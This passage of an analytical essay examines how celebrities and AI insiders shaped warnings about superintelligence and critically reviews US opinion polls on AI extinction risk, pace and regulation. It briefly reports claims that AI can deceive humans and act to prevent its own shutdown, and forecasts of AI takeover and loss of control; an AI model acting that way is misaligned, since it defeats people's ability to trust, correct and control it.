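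*Exploring expanding expertise* (Galanos, 2019) traces warnings like these from 2014 to 2018. Vassilis Galanos, who studies the sociology of technology, calls the speakers "expanding experts", people eminent in one field whom the public listens to on another. Hawking is the clearest example, because his work in physics gave him enormous authority as a scientist but no special knowledge of AI. In Galanos's account, the press spread the warnings, which then influenced policy documents in the European Union, Britain and the United States. AI specialists were largely absent from the debate.

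An expanding expert can also be a sceptic. Galanos's doctoral thesis, *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), discusses James Lighthill, a specialist in fluid dynamics who wrote a very critical report on AI research for the British government in 1973. Brian Oakley, who directed a British computing programme in the 1980s, called the report "paradise lost for the AI community".

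Galanos writes in the thesis that the warnings of the 2010s "triggered" regulation, but a chronology can't prove this. It can show that officials repeated a warning, but not that they would have ignored AI without it. Officials had other reasons to pay attention. Neural networks became much better at recognising images from 2012, and companies were putting AI into phones, cars and medical software.

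The regulation also had little to do with superintelligence. In 2021 the European Commission proposed a law defining AI as software that produces outputs such as predictions, recommendations and decisions. Galanos concludes that governments now understand AI as a narrow technical field, far from the old ambition of replicating intelligence. So Hawking and Musk may have helped persuade officials to act on AI, but the officials mostly worked on problems other than superintelligence.

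### Were the warnings only from outsiders?

Russell's part in the April 2014 article counts against the idea that outsiders invented the danger, since he is the author of a leading AI textbook. Dafoe and Russell (2016), in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, added that several founders of the field, including Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener, I. J. Good and Marvin Minsky, had pointed to the risk long before.

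Dafoe and Russell were replying to the AI researcher Oren Etzioni, who had published an article headlined "No, Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". Etzioni had asked experts only about when they expected superintelligence, and 67.5 percent, including Russell, had answered that it was more than 25 years away. Dafoe and Russell pointed out that a person can expect superintelligence to take more than 25 years and still think it dangerous.

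Bostrom, by contrast, had asked the 100 most cited AI researchers about harm, and more than half of those who replied saw at least a 15 percent chance that human-level machine intelligence would be bad or extremely bad for humanity. In a 2019 talk, *AI hype and experts*, Galanos called Bostrom's data suspicious as evidence of expertise. "Bad" also covers much milder outcomes than extinction, but a later survey asked specifically about extremely bad outcomes such as extinction. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which argues for a treaty, 38 percent of the respondents from top AI conferences in 2023 put the chance of such outcomes at 10 percent or more if AI came to outperform people at every task.

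The Canadian count suggests another correction to Galanos, because AI scientists did appear in the news. Bengio alone appeared about seven times as often as Hawking. But the scientists mostly appeared as advocates of the technology, and Hawking, a physicist, became its best-known critic.

It is also hard to say who counts as an expert on a machine that nobody has built. An engineer who writes image-recognition software knows what that software can do, but predicting how a far more capable system would behave, and whether governments could control it, also requires knowledge of politics, economics and philosophy. By that standard, Bostrom has a reasonable claim to be heard because he has spent much of his career on existential risk, while Hawking's claim is weak. AI specialists are not neutral judges either. Galanos interviewed 25 of them in Britain for the thesis, and many admitted that they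 often had to exaggerate a little to win funding.

### The insiders since 2023

In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks, left Google over fears about the technology he had helped create. Later that month the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement calling on the world to give the danger of extinction from AI the same priority as pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it, and so did the heads of three leading AI laboratories: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.

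Several signatories have also issued their own warnings. The treaty proposal quotes Bengio's estimate of a 20 percent chance of catastrophe and Amodei's of 10 to 25 percent. Altman has called superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". All three work in AI, so they cannot be dismissed as physicists commenting from outside the field. In a later talk, *The Social Construction of AI as Existential Risk*, Galanos examines how Hinton became a media commentator on the subject. Galanos notes that neural-network specialists had once avoided the label "AI", partly because they feared raising unrealistic expectations. By the time Hinton warned the public, most people used "AI" to mean neural networks.

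Critics now question the speakers' interests more than their knowledge. A company that says its product could end civilisation is also advertising the product's power. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) quotes Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, who told the US Congress that people in policy debates often treat talk of AGI as science fiction or "a marketing ploy", although engineers at the big technology companies pursue it as a serious goal. Some observers had earlier interpreted Musk's $10 million gift as an attempt to head off public hostility to AI. But a warning can be correct whatever the speaker's motives, and the commercial explanation fits Hinton poorly because he gave up his job at Google.

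Lists of worried celebrities hide these differences. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), an article on international law, names Hinton, Bengio and Hassabis among the prominent people who have expressed concern, along with the podcaster Lex Fridman, the politician Andrew Yang and Ray Kurzweil. Kurzweil's press profiles make clear that he does regard AI as a potential existential risk, but also that he expects it to bring far more good than harm, which a reader could not tell from the list alone.

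### Autumn 2026

By September 2026, the leaders of several AI companies had publicly supported slowing AI development. Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law so competitors could discuss safety, and Altman had said safety work did not need to wait for one. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' statements amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors. The Associated Press reported the case in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (September 2026).

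In November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued several of the same companies for the opposite reason. They wanted a court to block further development of the most advanced models, and they cited warnings from the companies' own leaders that AI could threaten humanity, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (November 2026). Chief executives' warnings can make headlines, as Hawking's could, but they can also be used as evidence against their companies.

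At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that month, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, told the audience there was "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. Hinton said at the same event that superintelligence was closer than expected and that nobody knew how to keep it under control. Forbes Australia covered both in an article whose headline began *'Sock puppets': the Hinton Lectures ring a three-year alarm bell* (November 2026). Christiano is well known among AI researchers but not to the general public, and Hinton's name on the event probably helped the forecast reach a business magazine.

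### Influence on the news and on governments

Famous people can clearly make a warning newsworthy, but it is harder to measure how much they changed news coverage as a whole. Crépel and Cardon (2022), in *Robots vs algorithmes*, collected 29,342 articles about AI and algorithms from 47 British and American news outlets between 2015 and 2019. The annual number of articles rose by 163 percent in that period, while coverage of art, culture, the economy and technology in general stayed fairly stable.

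*Robots vs algorithms* describes two kinds of criticism in news coverage of AI. One, which it calls prophecy, is about independent robots that people may fail to control. The other is about bias, discrimination, surveillance and censorship by the algorithms people already deal with every day. The article's English abstract calls a 2015 open letter a milestone in reviving older stories about AI's dangers. Its signatories included Musk, Hawking, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the linguist Noam Chomsky. The letter plausibly caused some of the prophetic coverage, but deep learning was also improving quickly in those years, and journalists would have written more about AI even without the letter.

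Dandurand and colleagues say that coverage of the 2023 letter calling for an AI pause overshadowed existing harms such as racism, disinformation and the exploitation of workers. But their newspaper sample ends in 2021, so they could not use it to test this claim.

The influence on politicians is easier to trace, because they sometimes name the source. In 2023 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, said that scientists and experts had declared AI an existential threat on a par with nuclear war, and that "we must take those warnings seriously." That September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the Center for AI Safety's statement in a speech to the European Parliament.

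Campaigners use the signatories' names deliberately. ControlAI is a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligence. Its *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* recommends showing politicians the statement, then the list of people who signed it, and briefly explaining who Hinton and Bengio are. Politicians looking down the list sometimes remark, "Oh, there's even Bill Gates." They already know who Gates is, though he has far less expertise in AI than the two scientists. ControlAI presents the list as a way to show that the claim is more than a stranger's opinion.

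According to ControlAI's later account, *What we learned from briefing 140 lawmakers on the threat*, more than 100 British parliamentarians had supported its campaign by February 2026. ControlAI has an interest in describing its methods as successful. Its briefings also relied on arguments and repeated conversations as well as famous names, so the total cannot show how many politicians the names persuaded.

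Official documents have been more cautious than the speeches. A UK government paper on possible futures for AI in 2030 found too little evidence to rule out an existential threat but noted that many experts considered it highly unlikely. In 2025, *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* criticized existing rules for still dealing separately with issues such as privacy, consumer safety and discrimination, and for not treating AI as an existential threat. Famous warnings have visibly influenced what some politicians say but have had much less effect on the law.

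### Does a famous messenger change minds?

People who find a celebrity's warning convincing may be responding to the argument or to the celebrity's name. To separate the two effects, researchers have to give different groups the same message from different speakers. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) did this in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, using a sample of 2,142 Americans chosen to represent the population. Their study was about AI's effect on the environment rather than existential risk.

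They randomly assigned participants to five groups. Four groups read a short text that was either positive or negative about AI's environmental impact and came from either a scientist or a journalist. The fifth group read nothing. Participants then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 to 100, and the fifth group's average rating was 8.5. The table shows how much each of the other groups differed from the fifth, after adjustment for characteristics such as age and earlier use of AI.

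| Message | From a scientist | From a journalist |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps the environment | +20.4 points | +20.7 points |
| AI harms the environment | −28.4 points | −30.4 points |

What the message said had a large effect, but who delivered it hardly mattered. The messenger made a significant difference to only one thing the researchers measured, people's preference for an AI-enabled fridge, which rose more when the good news came from a scientist. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about once in 28 comparisons, and the researchers made many comparisons. Brodeur and colleagues also cite a 2019 experiment on home heating in which four messengers made no difference.

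This is useful evidence against the idea that any expert label makes a message more persuasive. It is weaker evidence about fame, because the two messengers were very similar. The journalist was reporting scientists' findings, so both versions relied on scientific authority. Neither messenger was as well known as Hawking or Musk, or had a reputation like Musk's, which leads some people to trust him and others to distrust him. People may also rely more on a speaker's reputation when the subject is a machine that does not exist yet than when it is energy use, where they can check some of the claims.

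*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes another experiment, a survey that randomly gave AI experts one of four texts. Three were by the well-known writers Russell, Bill Joy and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who wrote a vivid account of the near future. The fourth was a *Wired* article about AI that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Russell's text explained why AI might pursue the wrong goals, while Joy's was mostly about other technologies. If one text proved more persuasive, the reason could be the author's name, the argument or the style, and the experiment cannot separate them.

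*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports surveys of people who attended an event at Harvard University. Among those who knew little about the subject, 60 percent raised their estimate of the risk and nobody lowered it. The few self-described experts who changed their estimates all lowered them. After the event, 96 percent of those who answered both surveys agreed that AI risk should be a global priority, compared with 70 percent in a national poll, which suggests the audience was not typical of the public. The newcomers may have responded to the speakers, their arguments or the mood in the room, which are even harder to separate at a public event.

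Some researchers think experts' public statements affect what people fear. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) summarises an argument by Neri and Cozman that such statements can make people more aware of existential risk, even though the idea comes more from experts' discussions than from actual incidents. This is plausible because nobody has experienced superintelligence, so people have to hear about it from someone. But a person can learn about a danger from Hinton without believing him, or believe him because of his argument rather than his fame.

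### The missing test of Kurzweil

None of these studies isolates Kurzweil's effect on public understanding of AI risk. To test this directly, researchers could randomly assign participants to read the same forecast under Kurzweil's name, Hinton's name, an unknown researcher's name or no name. They would also have to ask participants whether they recognised the names, because Kurzweil's fame can't influence people who have never heard of him. They could then repeat the test with a warning and a hopeful prediction, since his reputation might make one more convincing than the other.

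Even that experiment would not measure the influence Kurzweil may have had through other people. Galanos names him as one of the prominent figures who promoted the idea of humanlike machines around the turn of the century, when AI scientists were less visible. Journalists, film-makers and company founders have had more than two decades to borrow his ideas, so someone who has never heard of him may have picked up his picture of the future from them.

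## What the public believes about superintelligence

Most Americans think AI is developing too quickly, and most want the government to regulate it more. Their beliefs about superintelligence itself are harder to establish. Polls have found that 73 percent of Americans are concerned that AI could threaten human survival, but only 4 percent consider it the most likely cause of human extinction. Very few voters count AI among their most important issues. All the polls described here surveyed people in the United States, and opinion elsewhere may differ.

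### When people expect superhuman AI

The most direct evidence on when the public expects superintelligence comes from the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that received Musk's $10 million. It hired Bryson Gillette, a public affairs firm, to question 2,000 adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 49 percent expected superhuman AI within five years, or by about 2030, a year after Kurzweil's date for human-level AI. The same share expected "expert-level" AI, which can do a wide range of work as well as skilled professionals, within two years.

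In Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), respondents read a description of superhuman AI as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks", which is close to the usual definition of superintelligence. They also read that many researchers think the step from expert-level to superhuman AI could take months or even weeks. When asked when superhuman AI would arrive, they could choose "already exists", one of five periods, "never" or "not sure".

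A description like this ensures that all respondents are answering about the same concept, but it also gives people who have never thought about the subject a reason to pick an early date. The effect was probably limited here, because few respondents thought expert-level AI would quickly lead to superhuman AI, even though they had just read that many researchers expect this.

Other answers suggest that many people have no settled view. In the same survey, 67 percent thought someone would develop superhuman AI, and 23 percent thought that technical obstacles or the government would prevent it. In a YouGov poll of 1,770 adults for Yahoo later that October, 61 percent considered it somewhat or very likely that AI would keep improving but "never surpass human intelligence", Android Central reported. If both samples represent the same public, at least 28 percent of adults would have given both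 answers (67 plus 61, minus 100). A person can consistently call two opposite outcomes "somewhat likely", but doing so is a sign of uncertainty.

An earlier poll found higher expectations for AI. Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation, estimated that 67 percent of adults thought it at least moderately likely that AI would become more intelligent than people, and only 15 percent thought it not at all likely. It warned that pollsters asking about such an unfamiliar topic may collect "pseudo-opinions", answers that people make up because they were asked.

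### How likely people think disaster is

In April 2023, pollsters asked Americans about extinction in several different ways. The results vary enormously, though public opinion can't have changed that much in a month. The table below shows those results first, then three from 2026.

| Poll | What it asked | Answers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, April 2023 | Concern that AI will end the human race | Very or somewhat concerned | 46% |
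| YouGov, April 2023 | Likelihood that AI will cause extinction, with no time limit | Very or somewhat likely | 44% |
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | Extinction from AI within 50 years | Moderately likely or more | 22% |
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | Extinction from AI within 10 years | Moderately likely or more | 9% |
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | Single likeliest cause of extinction | AI | 4% |
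| The Argument, May–June 2026 | Extinction because of AI | Likely | 27% |
| Economist/YouGov, May–June 2026 | If anybody builds superintelligence, everyone will die | Agree | 22% |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Future AI could potentially threaten human survival | Very or somewhat concerned | 73% |

The first question in the table had the largest sample, 20,810 adults. YouGov asked, "How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility" that AI will end the human race. Rethink Priorities pointed out that people could read this as a question about how likely extinction is, how bad it would be, or how anxious they feel. Someone who puts the chance at 1 percent could reasonably be very concerned.

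YouGov's question about likelihood avoids that problem but sets no deadline, so a person who expects trouble in the year 3000 can answer "likely". Rethink Priorities added deadlines, and the share was lower, at 22 percent within fifty years and 9 percent within ten. Its answer scale also differed from YouGov's, so the deadlines may not explain the whole difference. But the same respondents used the same scale for both deadlines, so the change in deadline must explain most of the drop from 22 to 9 percent.

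The 4 percent comes from yet another question. Rethink Priorities asked people to pick the most likely cause of human extinction from a list, and an estimated 42 percent picked nuclear war. If 27 out of 100 people think AI will probably cause extinction, but 20 of them think nuclear war is even more likely and 3 think the same of climate change, only 4 will pick AI. A poll of these 100 people could accurately report either 27 percent or 4 percent, depending on the question. The list question can also overstate concern about AI, because people who think humanity will almost certainly survive still have to pick a cause.

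The number of answers a poll permits also affects its results. In August 2025, YouGov (2025) let 1,128 adults choose up to three likely causes of extinction, and 55 percent chose nuclear war. Part of the difference from 42 percent may be a real change in opinion, but people who can choose three causes will usually include the most familiar one.

The 27 percent comes from *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026), which reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters by The Argument, a political magazine, between 29 May and 3 June 2026. The figure is higher than 4 percent mainly because voters rated AI alone instead of comparing it with nuclear war. The two polls also questioned different populations, so the gap between them does not measure how much fear grew in the three years separating them.

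Another poll from the same week gives some support to The Argument's figure. YouGov (2026) asked adults whether they agreed with a claim by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, without naming him, that if anybody builds an artificial superintelligence, everyone on Earth will die. 22 percent agreed and 50 percent disagreed. The claim is conditional and treats extinction as certain, so a person could reject it and still think AI will probably destroy humanity. Still, about a quarter of Americans gave a very pessimistic answer in each poll, even though the questions were worded differently.

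Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported the largest figure on 30 September, with 38 percent of adults very concerned and 35 percent somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". This wording sets a low bar, since "could potentially" covers even remote possibilities and a threat to survival is not the same as extinction. The combined 73 percent is therefore the share of adults concerned about a possible threat, not the share who expect AI to kill everyone.

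Many of the 73 percent may be thinking of people misusing AI rather than a machine that escapes control. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52 percent chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose autonomous AI agents. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published twelve days earlier, found that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people. The two results are compatible, because a person can fear both dangers and fear human misuse more.

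### Slow it, regulate it or ban it

Polls have given the most consistent results on the pace of AI development. AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC, polled 2,140 adults on 24–28 September 2026 and found that 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). Pew Research Center found 63 percent in February (*Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026), and the Economist/YouGov poll found 65 percent around the start of June.

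These three figures are closer together than the public's views probably were. Pew gave people a "not sure" option, which 16 percent chose, while AP-NORC's three answers account for 99 percent of its respondents. Among people who gave Pew a definite answer, 75 percent said "too quickly" (63 of the 84 percent). AP-NORC's respondents were more likely than Pew's to say that the pace was about right (27 percent against 19) or too slow (8 percent against 2), but some of AP-NORC's respondents might have chosen "not sure" if they could have.

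Not every poll found a clear majority. In *The public wants a say in AI development*, Gold (2026) reported in mid-September that half of the voters in another survey thought AI was moving too fast. Those voters weren't necessarily thinking of superintelligence, and may have meant that AI was moving too fast for schools, workers or the electricity grid.

Questions about what to do give much less stable results, because support for a ban depends on the alternative offered. The AI Policy Institute, a group that studies and polls on advanced AI, tested this on 10–11 June 2026 by showing 1,007 likely voters two policies at a time and asking them to choose one (*The AI Safety Majority*, 2026).

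| Choice offered | Mandatory safety standards | Ban on more powerful AI | No regulation | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards or no regulation | 78% | Not offered | 8% | 14% |
| Standards or a ban | 66% | 21% | Not offered | 13% |
| A ban or no regulation | Not offered | 63% | 17% | 20% |

A campaigner could truthfully report that 63 percent of voters chose a ban, and an industry lobbyist could truthfully report that only 21 percent did. The two results are consistent, because someone who likes standards best, a ban second and no regulation least would choose the ban when the alternative was no regulation and reject it when the alternative was standards. The ban would have lasted only until research proved the more powerful systems safe.

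The Future of Life Institute reported that 64 percent of adults thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or ever. That total includes 30 percent who said "never" and about 34 percent who would accept superhuman AI once it met those conditions. Another 5 percent wanted companies to develop it as quickly as possible. In separate questions, 73 percent supported slow, heavily regulated development and 64 percent supported an immediate pause until AI is proven safe. At least 37 percent must have supported both, even though the two policies conflict. These people seem to have been endorsing caution in general more than a particular law.

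Bryson Gillette asked about superintelligence again at the end of September 2026, this time in a survey of 1,000 registered voters. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that 58 percent opposed companies building it and 61 percent thought humans would keep little or no control over it. The survey described superintelligent AI as smarter than humans at nearly everything, "including scientific research, strategy, and persuasion". Mentioning persuasion may have made some people uneasy, but it is a fair part of the definition.

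Support for stopping AI is lower when pollsters also offer the option of slowing it down. Quinnipiac gave adults four options. Thirty percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47 percent wanted them to slow down. CBS News also concluded that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reports on a poll about a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would both pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Voters who wanted only one of these measures could still have backed the bill, so the 68 percent does not measure support for a permanent ban on superintelligence.

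### Wording and sponsors

Rethink Priorities tested whether a more neutral question would lower support for a pause. In April 2023, YouGov had asked about the open letter calling for one, and support ranged from 58 to 61 percent across three versions of the question. One version mentioned that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed. Rethink Priorities wrote only that "some" had signed and added that other technology leaders disagreed. Supporters still outnumbered opponents, by 51 percent to 25 percent. The more balanced wording seems to have lowered support by seven to ten points, though the two organisations used different samples, so wording may not explain the whole difference.

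Agree-or-disagree statements are less reliable, since some respondents agree with almost anything that sounds reasonable. The AI Policy Institute found that 82 percent of voters agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they control it. Few people would object to that in the abstract, and the statement included no drawbacks. The Economist/YouGov poll tested five statements, some favorable to AI and some critical, and majorities agreed with most of them. But only 22 percent agreed with Yudkowsky, so respondents do not accept every statement.

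Poll results on whether AI does more harm than good depend heavily on the answer options. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 39 percent of adults said in 2026 that AI does more harm than good, 9 percent said more good than harm, and 52 percent said equal amounts of both. Quinnipiac, which asked about people's day-to-day lives and reported no middle category, found 53 percent for harm and 34 percent for good. Critics of AI would quote Gallup's 9 percent as evidence that few Americans see a net benefit, while the industry's defenders would prefer Quinnipiac's 34 percent.

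A poll's description of AI can also affect the result. In January 2023, Monmouth University described AI as "computers that can think for themselves" and found that 9 percent of respondents expected more good than harm. Three months later, Rethink Priorities found that 48 percent did. Rethink Priorities suggested that Monmouth's description might have made people imagine a hostile machine, but its own poll also offered more answer options, and it could not be sure what caused the gap.

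Advocacy groups that sponsor surveys rarely need to falsify anything, because they choose the questions and which answers to headline. The Future of Life Institute and the AI Policy Institute both want stronger safeguards, but they drew different conclusions from their surveys. The Future of Life Institute put "(or Prohibition)" in its report's title, while the AI Policy Institute concluded that voters prefer safe deployment to an outright ban. Each group's data partly supports its conclusion.

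Bryson Gillette found that people who knew more about AI worried more about it, but part of that link came from how the firm measured knowledge. It scored people on sixteen questions about what AI can already do. Among those with high scores, 79 percent considered possible human extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48 percent of those with low scores. The quiz gave credit for knowing that AI can deceive humans and act to prevent its own shutdown. Those answers are correct, but people who already worry about AI are more likely to know or guess them, so the quiz partly measured worry.

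The Future of Life Institute campaigns on AI, so its poll results are best checked against similar questions from pollsters that don't. Quinnipiac found that 86 percent supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". Even with that drawback in the wording, support was higher than the 73 percent the institute found for slow, heavily regulated development. The institute's figure for regulation therefore doesn't look inflated.

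### Samples and margins of error

A probability sample gives every member of the population a known chance of selection. AP-NORC and the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania use panels recruited this way. For one of its AI polls, Fox News selected voters at random from a national list and contacted them by telephone or text message. In an opt-in sample, people volunteer to take surveys, usually for money, and the pollster gives more weight to underrepresented groups. The AI Policy Institute and Rethink Priorities used opt-in samples.

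Weighting can correct for age or education, but not for every way volunteers differ from the public. People who answer online surveys for money may be more comfortable with technology than others of the same age and education. In 2023 the AI Policy Institute had YouGov repeat a set of its questions with the same wording, and the results were close. This offers some reassurance about the institute's panel, but it could not reveal bias in the wording. YouGov's respondents also volunteer, so both polls could share a bias from relying on volunteers.

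Bryson Gillette wrote that it had selected all its respondents at random, reaching them by text message and through a panel. If the panel's members were volunteers, choosing among them at random would not produce a random sample of the public.

The margin of error covers only the luck of the draw. For a simple random sample of *n* people, the 95 percent margin around a result near 50 percent is

1.96 × √(0.25 / *n*)

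With Annenberg's 1,320 respondents in summer 2026, this gives a margin of error of 2.7 percentage points. But weighting counts some respondents more than others, which makes the results less precise. Pollsters measure this loss of precision with the design effect and multiply the margin by its square root. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a design effect of 1.67, which raises the margin to about 3.5 points. A simple random sample of about 790 people would have the same margin.

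Bryson Gillette's stated margin of 2.2 points matches the simple formula for a sample of 2,000 people. The firm weighted its sample, so the margin seems to leave out the design effect, the extra uncertainty that weighting adds. AP-NORC questioned slightly more people but reported a larger margin, 2.9 points, probably because it counted more of the uncertainty. A reader comparing the two margins would think Bryson Gillette's poll was more precise.

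None of this explains the gap between 4 percent and 73 percent. Sampling error in these polls is usually three or four points, while changing a question's wording can move a result by forty points.

### Findings that hold up

Two findings hold across polls with different wording, samples and sponsors. The first is that few people want AI to develop faster. The share who said its progress was too slow was 1 percent in the Economist/YouGov poll, 2 percent in Pew's and 8 percent in AP-NORC's.

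The second is that people who want more regulation far outnumber those who want less. When Annenberg asked whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI, 68 percent said too little and 8 percent said too much. Only 9 percent opposed Quinnipiac's safety standards, and only 12 percent opposed strong regulation in the Future of Life Institute's survey. The AI Policy Institute asked about federal oversight in eight ways, and support ranged from 59 to 78 percent. Any one of these questions could be biased, but it would be hard to explain why all of them were biased in the same direction.

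Majorities of both parties hold these views, but the parties are less alike than some reports suggest. The AI Policy Institute called partisan differences "negligible" because Democrats and Republicans were only a few points apart on its main safety questions. In Annenberg's summer survey, 80 percent of Democrats and 58 percent of Republicans said the government had done too little. In AP-NORC's poll, 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans said AI was developing too fast, which is also a 22-point gap. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) found a much smaller gap on strict regulation, which 62 percent of Democrats and 57 percent of Republicans favoured.

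The share of people who expect extinction depends more on how the question is asked. About a quarter is a reasonable estimate for 2026 if the question sets no deadline and only people who answer "likely" or "agree" are counted. The share would probably be lower with a ten-year deadline, but none of these polls included that question in 2026.

### How opinion has changed

Few pollsters have asked the same question about AI for long. Our World in Data describes comparable opinion data on AI as rare and relies on two recurring YouGov surveys. In one of them, YouGov asks whether robots will ever surpass human intelligence.

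The available trends suggest that fear of AI fell after 2023 and then rose again. In April 2023, YouGov found that 46 percent of adults were concerned about AI ending the human race. The figure was 36 percent by late 2024, as MarketingProfs reported, and 37 percent in March 2025. YouGov (2025) found that it rose again later that year. The share of Gallup respondents who said AI does more harm than good also fell, from 40 percent in 2023 to 31 percent in 2025, then rose to 39 percent in 2026.

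The recent rise was steepest among people aged 18 to 29. The share of them who told Gallup that AI does more harm than good rose from 27 percent in 2024 to 47 percent in 2026. Their concern may be about jobs rather than superintelligence. In the last year of that period, they also became much more likely to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, a more immediate worry for someone starting a career.

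The best evidence on short-term change comes from Annenberg's panel survey, which interviewed the same 1,241 people in February–March and June–July 2026. The share of the full sample who wanted more regulation rose from 65.4 to 67.9 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval for the change ran from a fall of 2.1 points to a rise of 7.2. A more sensitive comparison of each person's own answers was also consistent with no change, so the data would not have justified a headline saying that support for regulation was rising.

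Rutgers found that overall confidence in AI to act in the public interest barely changed between late 2024 and August 2026, when it was 46 percent. But over that period, confidence fell from 56 to 44 percent among Democrats and rose from 45 to 56 percent among Republicans.

### Belief without priority

The Argument asked voters for their two most important issues, and only 6 percent included AI. About 27 percent of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, and 25 percent thought so but still left it out. That means about 93 percent of the voters who thought extinction likely left AI out, though the true share could be anywhere from 89 to 96 percent because the published figures are rounded.

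The same figures suggest that most voters who put AI in their top two issues do so for reasons other than fear of extinction. If 27 percent think extinction is likely, and 25 percent think so but leave AI out of their top two, only about 2 percent think so and include it. That is roughly a third of the 6 percent who include AI. The rest may care about jobs, data centres or children's use of chatbots.

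Jain's headline that these voters "don't care" is too strong. Choosing two issues requires a comparison, as does naming the most likely cause of extinction, and a voter who cares a great deal about AI may care even more about the cost of living and health care. Some voters may also leave AI out because they doubt that politicians can do anything about it. In the AP-NORC poll, 39 percent trusted neither party to handle AI well, while 23 percent trusted the Democrats and 21 percent trusted the Republicans.

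Other evidence suggests that the fear is shallow. In a 2023 Rethink Priorities survey, an estimated 72 percent of people worried only a little or not at all about AI's negative effects in daily life. Worry was more closely related to expecting net harm from AI than to believing it would cause extinction. Rethink Priorities thought this might be because losing a job is easier to imagine than the end of humanity.

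People also tend to see AI as a greater risk to society than to themselves. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025 for *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*. On a five-point scale, 48.6 percent rated the risk to society at one of the two highest levels, but only 24.1 percent rated the risk to themselves that high. People who rated the risk to society higher were probably thinking mostly of harms other than extinction, which would kill them too.

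Jain argues that the danger will remain theoretical for voters until they see its effects in their own lives, and that opinion could then move quickly. He compares it with abortion, where polls before the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* did not show how badly Republicans would suffer afterwards. Annenberg's panel contains a smaller example. Views on regulation hardly moved in four months, but opposition to new local data centres, which voters can see for themselves, rose from 49 to 61 percent.

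The Argument's poll also predates the autumn of 2026, when the AI companies' leaders called for a slowdown. Those calls may have made AI a higher priority for voters. In June, 74 percent of voters had already told the AI Policy Institute that they expected AI to become a more important political issue.

### In people's own words

Open-ended questions don't suggest answers, though someone still has to sort the replies. Between 23 March and 3 April 2026, the consulting firm Slingshot Strategies recorded spoken answers from 1,087 adults. Its report, *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026), found that when people described how they felt about AI in general, the largest group, 33 percent, was concerned but had mixed feelings. Their most common worries were lack of regulation, job losses, and misinformation and deepfakes, rather than extinction.

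Only a few people said, unprompted, that even AI's builders did not seem to control it, which is close to the worry that Vinge and Hinton have described. Later questions in the survey were much less neutral. One described an AI executive's warning of 10 to 20 percent unemployment and asked people how it made them feel, and 48 percent responded with fear or firm opposition to AI replacing workers. That result is better evidence of how people react to a frightening forecast than of what they believed beforehand.

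Many people seem to think of AI as a tool with limited intelligence. In the survey by Eom and colleagues, 41.5 percent agreed that generative AI can do only what humans tell it to do, and 20 percent agreed that it can tell right from wrong. In June 2026, 43 percent of adults told YouGov that AI was worse than humans at thinking and reasoning, while 17 percent thought it was better. People who see AI this way may still call it a threat to humanity, but they probably imagine a person directing it. That would fit Quinnipiac's finding that people worry more about human misuse than about autonomous machines.

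Others get their picture of superintelligence from films. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) carried an Associated Press interview with Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota. His main worry was losing his job, and he described driverless trucks running on the interstate day and night. He also mentioned *The Terminator*, in which "the robots came back and killed everybody". He did not know how things would turn out, and he added, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it".

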